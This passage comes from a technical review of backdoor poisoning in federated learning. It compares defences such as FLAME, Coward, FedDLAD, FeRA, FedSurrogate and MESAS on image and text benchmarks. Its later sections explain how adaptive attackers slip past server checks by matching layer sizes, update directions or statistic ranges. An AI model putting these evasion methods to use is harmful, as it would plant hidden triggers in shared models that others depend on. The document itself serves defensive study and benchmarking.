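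Each client takes many training steps in a row, so differences between clients' models accumulate until the server averages them. Clients with more images take more steps per pass over their data and tend to send updates with larger norms. Honest clients differ most in the last layers, possibly because early layers respond to edges and textures that all classes share. Many image backdoors also depend on the last layers.

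### A malicious client that does not stand out

In *Coward*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) examined how much a malicious client stands out among honest clients with very unequal data. They divided CIFAR-10 among 100 clients with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.3 and drew ten clients per round. The one malicious client had a dataset of ordinary size and skew. Its gradients were slightly shorter than those of most honest clients, which counts against the idea that learning two tasks at once makes an update noticeably long. In a two-dimensional projection of the final-layer weights, its models did not stand out in direction or distance. The honest clients most often mistaken for attackers were those with long gradients that varied a lot between rounds.

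This experiment had only one malicious client, and a two-dimensional projection discards most of the differences between models. A test might still separate the attacker in other directions or other layers. But existing defences did badly in the same setting. The table shows detection results for Dirichlet parameters of 0.9, which makes the clients' data mildly unequal, and 0.3, which makes it more unequal. BackdoorIndicator and Coward are active tests, in which the server plants a pattern in the global model.

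| Defence | True positives, 0.9 | False positives, 0.9 | True positives, 0.3 | False positives, 0.3 | Attack success, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 93.5% | 34.1% | 57.5% | 38.1% | 90.2% |
| FoolsGold | 44.0% | 44.3% | 60.5% | 57.2% | 84.5% |
| FLAME | 99.0% | 33.4% | 62.0% | 37.5% | 88.5% |
| BackdoorIndicator | 97.5% | 23.0% | 93.0% | 31.0% | 24.2% |
| Coward | 99.0% | 3.9% | 99.0% | 9.6% | 10.0% |

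An attack success rate of 10% on CIFAR-10 probably means the backdoor failed completely, since a clean model assigns about a tenth of the images to any one class.

With one malicious client among the ten in each round, FLAME's rates imply that it excluded an average of four clients per round at both settings, the most its majority rule allows. With more unequal data, FLAME therefore excluded the same number of clients on average, but it excluded honest clients more often and the malicious one less often. Its false-positive rate rose by only four points, while its true-positive rate fell by 37.

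An earlier paper, *Curse or Redemption?* (Zawad, Ali and colleagues, 2021), suggested that unequal data might even protect a model. It varied how many classes each client could hold. With half the clients malicious, attack success tended to fall as the data became more unequal, perhaps because each client's own classes outweighed the trigger in training. But the attack regained much of its effectiveness when malicious clients poisoned only their last training batch, and it worked better when their mix of classes resembled that of the whole population.

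Zawad and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between each client's last dense layer and that of the previous global model. Honest clients became less similar to the global model as their data became more unequal, and could be less similar than malicious ones. Zawad and colleagues did not compare layers, so another layer might have separated the two groups better.

Later experiments have not consistently found this protective effect. *Defending the Edge* (Obioma, Sun and Mustafa, 2025) reports that Neurotoxin succeeded against undefended CIFAR-10 models 89.84% of the time with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.7 and 93.74% of the time with 0.2.

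### What false alarms cost

In one test on handwritten characters, Li and colleagues measured a false-positive rate of 31.9% for Multi-Krum. FedSurrogate had a rate of 9.1% under the centralised attack on CIFAR-10. These numbers come from different experiments, so they don't rank the two defences, but they illustrate the range. In a round with 16 honest clients, a server would wrongly remove

16 × 0.319 = 5.1 clients, or 16 × 0.091 = 1.5 clients

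on average. Over 100 rounds, it would discard about 510 of 1,600 honest updates in the first case and about 146 in the second.

The damage depends on whether the false alarms repeatedly affect the same clients. If they were random, a rate of 31.9% would exclude each honest client in about one round out of three, and the model would still learn from everyone. If the server excluded the same five clients every round, the rate would be almost the same, 31.3%, but the model would learn nothing from them.

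Clients with rare classes are likely to be excluded first. If few clients have pictures of ships, the global model is bad at recognising them, so a client with many ship pictures makes large corrections that few others share. Excluding that client leaves the model bad at recognising ships, so the client's next update is unusual again. This is consistent with the finding that clients with long, variable gradients trigger the most false alarms, although Li and colleagues did not test rare classes separately.

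Main-task accuracy can hide a large drop in accuracy on one class. Suppose the model's accuracy on ships falls from 90% to 30%. If ships make up a tenth of the test pictures, main-task accuracy falls by six points. If they make up a hundredth, it falls by 0.6 points, which is easy to mistake for random variation. In both cases, a client that mostly needs to recognise ships gets a model that fails most of the time. Testing whether a defence is fair would require reporting accuracy for each class or client, and how often the defence excludes each client.

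The accuracy lost by excluding honest clients varies widely between tests. With a Dirichlet parameter of 0.3, FLAME excluded 37.5% of honest clients in Li and colleagues' tests, yet the model reached 91.8% accuracy, 1.4 points more than with Coward. The attack began only after 1,000 rounds of training, when the model had probably already learned most of what it could from those clients' data. By contrast, Ding, Yang and Huang found in *FedDLAD* (2025) that Krum, which keeps a single update per round, reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 77.8% to 45.6% with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5.

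### FedDLAD: a second check and a pardon

FedDLAD tries to catch attackers that the first filter has accepted and to recover honest clients that it has rejected. Each round has three steps:

1. The server computes the cosine distances between the clients' whole models and applies COF, the outlier score that FLD uses on single layers. This divides the clients into a trusted and an untrusted group.
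2. For each parameter, it finds the first and third quartiles of all clients' updates, Q₁ and Q₃. It reverses the sign of any value outside the range from Q₁ − μ(Q₃ − Q₁) to Q₃ + μ(Q₃ − Q₁), where μ controls how strict the check is.
3. It averages the trusted updates into a reference and measures each untrusted update's cosine similarity to it. It pardons up to n untrusted clients, choosing those with the highest positive similarity, and includes their updates in the final average.

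If the quartiles are 0.1 and 0.3 and μ is 1.5, the normal range is −0.2 to 0.6. A value of 0.9 becomes −0.9, which is further outside the range. The second step therefore pushes the model away from whatever the client was trying to teach it, rather than bringing outliers back into the range. This probably explains why it works better than milder treatments. Across four image datasets, reversing the sign of outliers reduced attack success to 2.4% on average, while setting them to zero or to the median left it above 40% even on CIFAR-10, where those two treatments did best.

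Ding and colleagues used 50 clients, ten of them malicious, and drew 25 per round. On non-IID data, they added the steps one at a time:

| Version | Attack success, Fashion-MNIST | Attack success, SVHN (house numbers) | Attack success, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COF alone | 96.3% | 85.6% | 50.0% | 73.3% |
| COF and sign reversal | 1.8% | 1.8% | 8.2% | 74.4% |
| Full FedDLAD | 3.5% | 0.5% | 4.7% | 76.2% |

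Nearly all the protection comes from reversing signs. COF alone kept attack success at or below 0.5% on IID data, so the second check is needed only for non-IID data.

The design assumes that unusual values are malicious and that attackers are too few to move the quartiles. If more than a quarter of the clients in a round send the same inflated value, that value can become the third quartile and count as normal. The first assumption is a problem for honest clients with rare data. If only one client has pictures of ships, the parameters it changes most may be outliers. The server would then train the model away from ships, which is worse than excluding the client.

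The pardon is also less useful for such clients because it favours updates that resemble the trusted average. FedSurrogate's restoring step similarly relies on a score measured relative to the average client. Ding and colleagues write that pardoning improves fairness, but they report only overall accuracy and attack success.

### Comparing how models group pictures

Two models can behave alike even when their parameters differ. *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes that the server compare the models' outputs on the same inputs. The server runs each client's model on 100 clean test examples per class. For each model, it then calculates the cosine distance between the output vectors for every pair of examples to find which examples the model treats as similar.

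To compare two clients, the server computes one minus the correlation between their lists of distances. Suppose the inputs are two pictures of ships and one of a cat. One client's model puts the ships 0.1 apart and places them 0.8 and 0.9 from the cat. A second model's distances, in the same order, are 0.05, 0.4 and 0.45. These are all half of the first model's, so the difference between the two clients is 0. A third model places the first ship near the cat, with distances of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.9, and differs from the first model by 1.29.

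The server looks for outliers with the local outlier factor, which compares the density around a client's neighbours with the density around the client itself. A score near 1 is normal, and the server usually removes clients above 1.5. It then recalculates the scores, because several malicious clients can make one another look less isolated. If the remaining clients are still unusually far apart, it lowers the cutoff.

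Zhang and colleagues tested the method with ten clients, up to 40% of them malicious. Averaged over three image and two text datasets with non-IID data, it flagged 1.6% of honest clients and missed 0.6% of malicious ones. At that rate, 16 honest clients would produce about one false alarm every four rounds. In the image tests, however, malicious clients made ten passes over their data and honest ones made five, so the method may partly have detected the extra training. Extra training can't be the whole explanation, because in the text tests all clients made one pass and the method made no errors.

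The bigger limitation is that the only non-IID setting tested was a Dirichlet parameter of 0.9. In Li and colleagues' tests, FLAME also caught 99% of malicious clients at 0.9 but failed at 0.3. A client that trains almost entirely on pictures of ships might begin to label most pictures as ships, which would distort its distances even without an attack. The method also assumes an honest majority and a server with clean examples of every class. It uses early rounds to set the limit on distances between honest clients, assuming that nobody attacks that soon.

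### FeRA: updates that are too consistent

Obioma and colleagues based their defence, FeRA, on the opposite expectation. A backdoor has to work reliably round after round, so they expect malicious training to change a model in a narrow, consistent way.

The server passes 64 pictures through each client's model and through the global model, and records the representations just before the final layer. Let H_i and H be the two sets of representations, with one row per picture. FeRA measures how much the change H_i − H varies between pictures, using the largest eigenvalue of its covariance matrix, which is the variance in the direction where the change varies most. It also measures the total size of the change and combines the two values with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. A client is suspicious if it meets three conditions at once:

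- its combined value is in the lower half of all clients;
- its whole model's cosine similarity to the global model is in the lower half;
- its highest cosine similarity to any other client is in the top 40%.

If these conditions were independent, they would flag 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 10% of honest clients even without an attack. A separate test flags clients whose changes vary far more than usual. FeRA multiplies flagged clients' updates by 0.1 instead of removing them, so an honest client flagged by mistake loses 90% of its influence.

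On CIFAR-10, attack success averaged 1.70% over eight attacks with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5 and 1.92% with 0.2. At 0.1 the average rose to 7.63%, and three of the attacks succeeded between 12% and 19% of the time. Under the Neurotoxin attack with a parameter of 0.2, main-task accuracy was 84.05%, compared with 88.26% without a defence.

Obioma and colleagues assume that varied data give honest clients varied representations. But when data are non-IID, clients differ more from one another and each client's own data are less varied. A client that has only pictures of ships may change its representation of every picture in much the same way, which is the behaviour FeRA is designed to detect in attackers. This could explain the weaker results at 0.1.

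In tests of FeRA, the choice of layer mattered even more than the data split. With a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5, the Neurotoxin attack succeeded 1.35% of the time when FeRA used the layer before the classifier, 10.63% when it used a middle layer, and 92.84% when it joined early, middle and late layers into one list. The extra layers gave the server more information but hid the signal, much as checking the whole update does.

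### When deviation and agreement mislead

FLAME looks for clients that deviate from the group, and FoolsGold looks for clients that agree too closely. Li and colleagues tested both on CIFAR-10 with several malicious clients, which either shared a backdoor or each planted a different one:

| Malicious clients | FLAME, true positives | FLAME, false positives | FoolsGold, true positives | FoolsGold, false positives |
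|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, same backdoor | 100% | 14.3% | 100% | 34.2% |
| 70%, same backdoor | 31.3% | 57.8% | 100% | 12.8% |
| 70%, different backdoors | 10.6% | 74.8% | 23.4% | 62.7% |

An update that deviates from the others is a useful sign of an attack when most clients are honest and have similar data. Deviation is misleading when honest clients differ a lot, or when there are enough attackers to shift what counts as normal. Looking for updates that are unusually similar to each other still works when most clients are malicious, provided that the attackers share a goal. This check fails when there is only one attacker or when each attacker plants a different backdoor, and it produces false alarms when honest clients have nearly the same data.

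FeRA's three conditions require a suspicious client to be both far from the global model and close to another client. This protects an honest client whose data are unlike anyone else's. But two honest clients that share a rare class may be far from the global model and close to each other, so FeRA could flag them.

### Coward: planting a mark and watching what happens to it

BackdoorIndicator is an active test that avoids comparing clients with each other. It plants an association between unrelated pictures and labels in the global model, then checks whether the association survives each client's training. A backdoor with the same target label tends to preserve the association, so the server flags clients whose models retain it. However, neural networks often assign unfamiliar pictures to some class with high confidence, so an honest client's model may appear to have kept the association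 by chance.

Li and colleagues therefore reversed the test. They found that a new backdoor tends to overwrite an earlier one with a different target label, while ordinary training weakens the earlier one less. Coward uses this effect as follows:

1. The server takes 1,000 pictures unrelated to the task, such as handwritten characters for a model that classifies photographs. It gives each type of character a fixed label from the real task.
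2. It adds a nearly invisible trigger to a fifth of them and labels those "class 8". This is the mark.
3. It briefly trains the global model on these pictures, with a penalty for changing the model too much, and sends the model to the clients.
4. When the clients return their models, it tests how many marked pictures each one still assigns to class 8. It excludes a client if the share is below 5%.

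A model that confidently assigns unfamiliar pictures to one class can now fail the test only if that class is not class 8, and even then the trigger usually outweighs this tendency. With a Dirichlet parameter of 0.3, Coward flagged 9.6% of honest clients, compared with 31.0% for BackdoorIndicator. The server tests each client separately, so it needs no honest majority. With 70% of clients malicious and sharing one backdoor, Coward caught all of them and flagged 11.2% of honest clients. When the malicious clients planted different backdoors, it caught 86.2% of them.

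Unequal data still cause some false alarms. When Li and colleagues raised the limit from 1% to 20%, the false alarm rate rose from 1.3% to 13.9%, because some honest clients with very skewed data also lost the mark. The clients most at risk of being falsely flagged are similar to those that passive defences tend to exclude.

Coward also assumes that the attacker's target class differs from the mark's. Li and colleagues report that backdoors with the same target reinforce each other. An attacker that targets class 8 could therefore preserve the mark and pass. In the main tests the attacker targeted class 0. Li and colleagues also tested an attacker that guesses the mark's class and adds its own mark. When it changed its guess every round, the true-positive rate fell from 100% to 62.5%, but attack success rose only from 10.1% to 22.9%, because the added mark interfered with the attacker's backdoor.

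## Attackers who make each layer look ordinary

Most attackers in the tests so far did not design their updates around the defence. An attacker who knows which statistics the server computes can train a model that performs the main task and responds to the trigger while keeping each statistic within the range that honest clients produce. Scoring layers separately doesn't rule this out, because the attacker can add each layer's score as a constraint during training.

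### How a statistic becomes a constraint

Suppose the server computes K statistics for each update and accepts the update if every statistic lies within a normal range:

a_k ≤ s_k(Δ_i) ≤ b_k for k = 1, …, K

The attacker then looks for a backdoored update that meets the same K conditions. ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, so even two statistics for each of its 62 layers give only 124 conditions. Honest clients have to pass too, so the server can't make the ranges very narrow, and non-IID data widen them. This count doesn't prove that a suitable backdoored update exists, since the conditions might restrict exactly the changes the backdoor needs.

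In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) give a more general argument based on the distance between malicious and honest updates. Defences that filter outliers or limit each client's influence work best when this distance is large. But the server has to accept some updates for the model to learn, so a malicious update that is close enough to the honest ones will pass. They conclude that every defence of this kind leaves a gap that an attacker can exploit. The argument does not show that an update that passes can also carry a working backdoor. An exact copy of an honest update, for example, passes every test and does no harm. Only experiments can show whether an update can pass and still do harm.

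### What each statistic leaves open

| Statistic | What it restricts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the whole update | Total size | Direction, and how the length divides among layers |
| Length of each layer | Size of each layer's change | Direction within each layer |
| Cosine similarity to one reference | Angle to the reference | Length, and all directions at that angle |
| Number of parameters that increase | The count | Which parameters increase, and by how much |
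| Signs of the largest changes | Direction of those changes | All smaller changes |

Updates at the same angle to a reference can still point in very different directions. If the reference is (1, 0, 0), the updates (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0) both have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.6 to it, but their similarity to each other is −0.28. A server that checks only length and similarity to the reference can't distinguish them.

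Comparing clients with one another is stricter, but the check has to tolerate the differences among honest clients. If two updates have a cosine similarity of c, the component of one that is perpendicular to the other is √(1 − c²) of its length, or 14% at a similarity of 0.99. If honest clients typically have a similarity of 0.8 to one another, an attacker can match that value with a perpendicular component that is 60% of its update's length.

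### An attacker who sees every honest update

Fenaux and colleagues tested defences on IID CIFAR-10 data with 20 clients. Their attacker knows the server's algorithm and settings and sees all honest updates before sending its own. Real attackers are unlikely to know this much. Fenaux and colleagues chose a worst case, as cryptographers do, because a defence that withstands it should also withstand weaker attackers. They treat an attack success rate of 50% as the limit:

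| Defence | Malicious clients needed to break it | Attack success with that number | Attack success with eight malicious clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 1 | 97.34% | 99.98% |
| Limit on update length | 1 | 90.49% | 99.97% |
| FLAME | 2 | 55.61% | 98.25% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | 98.86% | 99.30% |

Multi-Metrics, a defence from 2023, scores clients by two kinds of distance and by cosine similarity, then keeps the 30% with the best scores. It held out longest, but most of the tests in earlier sections assumed that at least four in 20 clients were malicious.

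Fenaux and colleagues claim that their attacks break 13 defences, but they tested only seven. They did not test AlignIns, but they argue that because its sign check covers only the largest 30% of each update, an attacker could hide a backdoor in the rest. This is plausible. None of the seven tested defences scores a client's layers separately to decide whether to exclude that client.

### Matching the size of each layer

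Attackers can also succeed with much less knowledge. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Federated Learning via Adaptive Layer-wise Gradient Alignment* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, ICCV 2025) presents an attack that keeps the size of every layer of a malicious update within the usual range for that layer. The attacker sees neither the honest updates nor the server's defence.

The experiments used 100 clients. In each round, the server drew ten, exactly one of which was malicious. The table shows how FLAME, which clusters whole models by cosine distance, performed on non-IID CIFAR-10 data with ResNet-18. Layer poisoning is the attack by Zhuang and colleagues that confines the backdoor to critical layers.

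| Attack | Malicious updates accepted | Honest updates accepted | Average attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backdoor training | 1% | 75% | 7.01% |
| Layer poisoning | 90% | 65% | 89.72% |
| Matching layer sizes | 88% | 64% | 97.54% |

FLAME stopped the ordinary backdoor but did worse than chance against the other two attacks. Under the size-matching attack, it accepted about 6.6 of the ten updates per round and let the malicious update through 88% of the time. Accepting the same number at random would have let it through 66% of the time. FLAME also rejected about three honest clients per round, which raised the malicious client's share of the average from 10% to about 15% when its update was accepted.

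Adding more distance measures didn't help. On average over five runs, Multi-Metrics accepted the malicious update in 79% of rounds but accepted only 25% of honest updates, and the attack succeeded 97.52% of the time.

Yang and colleagues also tested an attack that matches only the size of the whole update. On VGG19, another image classifier, FLAME accepted 90% of malicious updates with either version, so matching each layer didn't make the attack harder to detect. But it raised average attack success from 45.79% to 97.46%, probably because a single limit on the whole update shrinks some layers more than necessary.

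The study's eight defences don't include FLD or FedSurrogate, so it doesn't show how those would fare. A defence that compares directions layer by layer might still catch the attack, because changing a layer's length doesn't change its direction. But a single malicious client raises the average disagreement in a backdoored layer only a little, so FedSurrogate might not select that layer.

### FedSurrogate against layer-aware attackers

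Abacha and colleagues tested FedSurrogate, which clusters clients on the layers where they disagree most, against three attacks that take layers into account. Besides layer poisoning, they used two attacks of their own. One makes every layer of a malicious update point in nearly the same direction as an honest one. The other also confines the backdoor to a few layers in which the malicious and honest versions are most alike. These are the results on CIFAR-10 with four malicious clients among 20:

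| Attack | Main-task accuracy | Attack success | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer poisoning | 84.69% | 1.08% | 95.5% | 16.4% |
| Matching directions | 87.54% | 1.28% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Matching directions, few layers | 87.59% | 2.54% | 99.8% | 3.1% |

On CIFAR-100, attack success was at most 0.26% and the false-positive rate at most 2.8%.

The result for layer poisoning is the most convincing, because other researchers designed the attack and it worked well against FLAME in experiments by Yang and colleagues, although in a different setup. Layer poisoning was also the hardest of the three attacks to detect. FedSurrogate missed about 18 of 400 malicious updates over 100 rounds, a true-positive rate of 95.5%. It also wrongly flagged between two and three honest clients per round on average, a false-positive rate of 16.4%. Main-task accuracy was about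 three points lower than under the ordinary centralised attack.

The defence's developers designed the other two attacks and don't report how often these succeed without a defence. They suggest that confining the backdoor to a few layers also weakens it, so the low success rate may be partly due to the weaker backdoor.

Abacha and colleagues say these attackers have full knowledge of the defence, but both of their attacks imitate only the directions of honest layers. FedSurrogate's second stage uses a score that also depends on an update's length, and none of the three attacks is designed to keep this score in the normal range. The tests are therefore good evidence that the defence works against attackers who target the clustering stage, but little evidence that it works against those who target both stages.

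### Scores kept over many rounds

Abacha and colleagues say FedSurrogate resists these attackers because its second stage averages each client's scores over all rounds. An attacker then has to look ordinary most of the time, which means attacking less often or more weakly. This explanation is reasonable, but there is no test of FedSurrogate without the averaging to confirm it.

The setup also favours a defence that averages each client's scores across rounds. All 20 clients take part in every round, so the server has 100 scores for each client by the end of training. If it instead drew ten of 100 clients per round, it would have about ten scores for each. A single unusual score would then have more effect on the average, and the server would find it harder to distinguish a persistent attacker from an honest client with unusual data.

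Yang and colleagues found that every attack they tested became less effective when the attacker acted in fewer rounds. When the attacker acted in only one round in five, layer poisoning lost nearly all its effect, particularly on CIFAR-100, but the attack that matches layer sizes still worked against FLAME and Multi-Krum. Neither defence keeps scores from earlier rounds, so it remains unclear whether doing so would have caught such an occasional attacker.

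### Layers chosen afresh each round

FedSurrogate reselects its clustering layers every round, so an attacker who wants to hide a backdoor in unchecked layers can't be sure which ones those will be. To be safe, the attacker has to make every layer look ordinary, which leaves less room for the backdoor than disguising a known set of layers would.

Changing which layers are checked helps less against an attacker who already makes every layer look ordinary, since that attacker doesn't need to know the selection. FedSurrogate changes the selection only in a stage that has no memory. Its second stage has a memory, but the layers it uses are fixed and published.

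The low attack success rates are only indirect evidence that changing the layers used for clustering helps, because Abacha and colleagues didn't run the same attacks against a version that always clusters on the same five layers.

### Several unlike statistics at once

The three measures in Multi-Metrics are closely related, since all of them depend on how far apart two models are or how their directions differ. Krauß and Dmitrienko (2023), in *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations*, propose a defence called MESAS, which uses six statistics chosen so that changing one tends to disturb another:

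- the distance between the client's model and the global model;
- the cosine distance between them;
- the number of parameters that increased;
- the variance of the parameters;
- the largest change in any parameter;
- the smallest change that isn't zero.

MESAS computes all six statistics for the whole model and for each layer. For each one, it tests whether the clients' values are spread evenly around the median. If they are not, it divides the clients into two groups and excludes the smaller one. It then repeats the tests on the remaining clients until it finds no more signs of an attack.

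Krauß and Dmitrienko tested MESAS on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, nine of them malicious. FoolsGold, which checks only the final layer, reduced attack success to 1.85% against ordinary attackers. When the attackers poisoned more of their data and sent a final layer like an honest client's, attack success rose to 63.54% with FoolsGold but was 1.95% with MESAS. In another test, the attackers matched the distances of honest models, and attack success was 84.53% with FLAME and 1.85% with MESAS.

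They also attacked MESAS itself. They matched both distances and the largest and smallest changes, but this disturbed the variance and the number of increased parameters. In a few experiments they also matched the variance, but main-task accuracy fell heavily. They never matched the number of increased parameters, because it changes in jumps and ordinary training gets no signal about how to adjust it.

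This is the most direct evidence that combining different kinds of statistics makes an attacker's task harder, but it comes from the developers' own attacks. One kind of training can't control the count, but another method might. Fenaux and colleagues expect their worst-case attacker to defeat MESAS too, but they did not test this and note that the MESAS code is not public. *Automatic Adversarial Adaption for Stealthy Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, a later paper by Krauß, König and colleagues, shares two authors with MESAS. It describes an automatic way to keep a malicious update within several ranges at once, and presents this as a challenge to defences that rely on multiple statistics.

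Checking more statistics also raises the chance of a false alarm. With 62 layers plus the whole model, MESAS would compute 63 × 6 = 378 values per client. It applies four statistical tests to each set of values, for a total of 1,512 tests. If each test had a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a round without an attack would produce about 1.5 false alarms on average, and each one could exclude several honest clients. Krauß and Dmitrienko report that MESAS doesn't slow training when there is no attack. In one of their non-IID tests under attack, it wrongly excluded two of the 11 honest clients.

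### Cleaning the model after averaging

Fenaux and colleagues suggest combining a filter with a second defence that has the opposite weakness. After averaging, the server trains the global model further on a small set of clean pictures, which removes weakly planted backdoors but not strong ones. An attacker then has to make the backdoor weak enough to pass the filter but strong enough to survive the extra training.

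Extra training alone failed against a single malicious client, with an attack success rate of 87.47%. In combination with three of the filters, it kept the rate below 50% even with eight malicious clients among 20:

| Filter | Attack success, IID data | Main-task accuracy, IID data | Attack success, non-IID data | Main-task accuracy, non-IID data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 13.66% | 74.86% | 12.63% | 70.14% |
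| Krum | 26.87% | 76.03% | 19.94% | 73.32% |
| Multi-Metrics | 35.51% | 79.56% | 37.89% | 74.31% |

This is a large improvement on the rates above 98% without the extra training. Fenaux and colleagues call all three combinations "undefeated", but with Multi-Metrics the trigger still worked on more than a third of the pictures. The extra training helped less when the filter was a limit on update length, where four malicious clients were enough to bring attack success to 67.86%.

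This defence makes the attack less effective, but its extra training can also reduce main-task accuracy. With FLAME and eight malicious clients, accuracy on IID data fell from 80.06% to 74.86%. The server also needs 2,000 clean, labelled pictures, nearly as many as the 2,400 that an average client holds.

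## Why published results disagree

AlignIns filters clients by the overall direction of their updates and the signs of their largest changes. In tests by Xu and colleagues on non-IID CIFAR-10, it kept attack success at 1.70%. When Abacha and colleagues re-ran it as a baseline for FedSurrogate, a comparable attack with the full trigger succeeded 87.76% of the time on non-IID data and 0.23% of the time on IID data.

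### Two tests of AlignIns

The two non-IID tests look alike at first. Both used 20 clients, four of them malicious, and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5. They differed in these respects:

| | Xu and colleagues | Abacha and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | ResNet9 | ResNet-18 |
| Malicious clients' data poisoned | 50% | 30% |
| Rounds | 150 | 100 |
| Passes over the data per round, honest clients | 2 | 2 |
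| Passes over the data per round, malicious clients | 2 (one figure for all clients) | 5 |
| Trigger | Plus shape | 3×3 red square |
| Attack success without a defence | 86.33% | 99.77% |
| Attack success with AlignIns | 1.70% | 87.76% |

The share of poisoned data is unlikely to explain the gap. Xu and colleagues also ran their attack with 30% of the data poisoned, and it succeeded 2.48% of the time against AlignIns.

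The larger network can't be the whole explanation either, because AlignIns also failed on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, where Abacha and colleagues used a network of only four layers. Attack success rates were 99.93% and 95.42%, compared with the 0.36% and 0.01% that Xu and colleagues had reported on the same datasets. Training length also seems unimportant, since AlignIns worked on CIFAR-100 in both papers with 100 rounds.

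The extra passes by malicious clients are a more plausible explanation for AlignIns's failure. With 30% of the data poisoned and no defence, the backdoor worked 42.34% of the time in the original setup and 99.77% of the time in the re-test, so the re-test used a much stronger attack. The trigger and the network may also have strengthened it. But Abacha and colleagues describe no change to the malicious training for IID data, where AlignIns stopped the attack. The extra passes could therefore explain the failure only in combination with unequal data.

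In the re-test, AlignIns flagged 33.5% of malicious clients and 40.3% of honest ones, which is worse than choosing clients at random. On average, about 2.7 of the four attackers and 9.6 of the 16 honest clients passed the filter. Attackers made up 22% of the accepted clients, compared with 20% of all clients, so only the clipping step could still have limited the backdoor.

Abacha and colleagues do not list the settings they used for AlignIns. The filter removed about 39% of all clients, so its limits were probably tighter than the 2.0 standard deviations at which AlignIns failed in its developers' tests. In those original experiments, AlignIns without clipping worked on IID data but not on non-IID data, so omitting the clipping would produce a similar pattern. But nothing in the paper indicates that Abacha and colleagues left this step out. Both teams have published their code, so others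 can check.

Neither paper isolates the cause. Both also used simulated data splits, and neither reports how much its results vary between runs.

### FedGrad and FLAME in the same re-test

Abacha and colleagues also re-ran FedGrad, which looks mainly at the final layer, and FLAME, which clusters whole models. These are the results on non-IID CIFAR-10:

| Defence | Attack | Attack success | Main-task accuracy | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
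|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignIns | Centralised | 87.76% | 87.79% | 33.5% | 40.3% |
| AlignIns | DBA | 1.03% | 87.75% | 35.0% | 42.2% |
| AlignIns | Neurotoxin | 93.23% | 87.23% | 30.5% | 41.9% |
| FedGrad | Centralised | 0.86% | 80.88% | 100% | 71.5% |
| FedGrad | DBA | 0.88% | 82.08% | 100% | 54.2% |
| FedGrad | Neurotoxin | 99.93% | 82.26% | 1.0% | 98.0% |
| FLAME | Centralised | 1.91% | 83.24% | 99.8% | 31.9% |
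| FLAME | DBA | 2.12% | 83.19% | 99.8% | 31.9% |
| FLAME | Neurotoxin | 1.33% | 83.48% | 100% | 31.9% |

FedGrad caught every malicious client in its developers' component test on CIFAR-10. In the re-test it did so again under two attacks, but under Neurotoxin its true-positive rate fell to 1.0% and it flagged 98.0% of honest clients. It therefore separated the two groups almost perfectly but mislabelled them. One likely reason is that FedGrad identifies the honest group by finding a client with close neighbours, and Neurotoxin can make malicious updates resemble one another. Neurotoxin also succeeded 99.92% of the time against FedGrad on IID data, so differences between clients' data do not explain the failure.

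FLAME stopped all three attacks but flagged about 32% of honest clients, largely because of its majority rule, which requires it to keep at least 11 of 20 clients. If it keeps exactly 11 honest clients, it excludes the four attackers and five of the 16 honest clients, a false-positive rate of 31%. The measured rate was between 31.4% and 32.0% on all four image datasets, so FLAME probably kept the smallest permitted cluster in nearly every round. In a round without attackers, keeping only 11 clients would exclude nine of 20 honest clients, or 45%.

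Main-task accuracy, averaged over the three attacks, was 83.30% with FLAME and 90.05% without a defence. The noise that FLAME adds to the model may account for part of this difference.

The re-tests also have problems. SPMC, a defence that reweights clients by how well they agree with groups of others, had a true-positive rate of 1.0% and a false-positive rate of 7.2% in all nine tests on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Detection rates are very unlikely to be identical across three datasets and three attacks, so there may be an error in the re-implementation, or in how Abacha and colleagues count detections for a method that changes weights instead of excluding clients. They also ran Snowball, another baseline, without its warm-up stage to fit it into 100 rounds. This version flagged about 88% of honest clients, which may be weak evidence about the complete method.

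### BackFed: a shared benchmark

One remedy is to test every method in the same software and under the same conditions. Dao and colleagues built BackFed for this purpose. It includes 14 attacks and 17 defences, and standardises the datasets, networks, client sampling, attack schedule and metrics. For defences that use a server learning rate, it sets that rate to 0.1.

BackFed trains ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5. The server draws ten clients per round. The attacker controls 10% of the clients and poisons 20 of the 64 images in each training batch. The attack starts only after the model has trained for 2,000 rounds without attackers and for another 300 with the defence in place. It lasts 300 rounds, and Dao and colleagues then measure how long the backdoor survives over another 300. The server has no clean validation data.

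BackFed also includes datasets with natural differences between clients. In FEMNIST, each client is one of 3,550 writers of handwritten characters, and in the Reddit dataset, each client is one of 83,293 authors.

The table shows how five detectors performed against a fixed trigger. BackdoorIndicator is an active test, DeepSight inspects the models before clustering them, and FLDetector tests whether an update is consistent with the client's earlier ones.

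| Detector | True positives, CIFAR-10 | Attack success, CIFAR-10 | True positives, FEMNIST | Honest clients flagged in rounds without attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 11.5% | 84.2% | 69.4% | 39.3% |
| DeepSight | 10.4% | 68.2% | 93.7% | 25.6% |
| Multi-Krum | 83.0% | 12.2% | 26.3% | 0.0% |
| BackdoorIndicator | 66.6% | 81.6% | 42.7% | 99.1% |
| FLDetector | 20.0% | 51.9% | 21.4% | 5% |

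Without a defence, the attack succeeded 58.2% of the time on CIFAR-10, so FLAME and two of the other detectors either raised that rate or failed to lower it. The detectors' ranking also depends on the dataset. Multi-Krum caught the most attackers on CIFAR-10 and DeepSight the fewest, but on FEMNIST DeepSight ranked first and Multi-Krum fourth.

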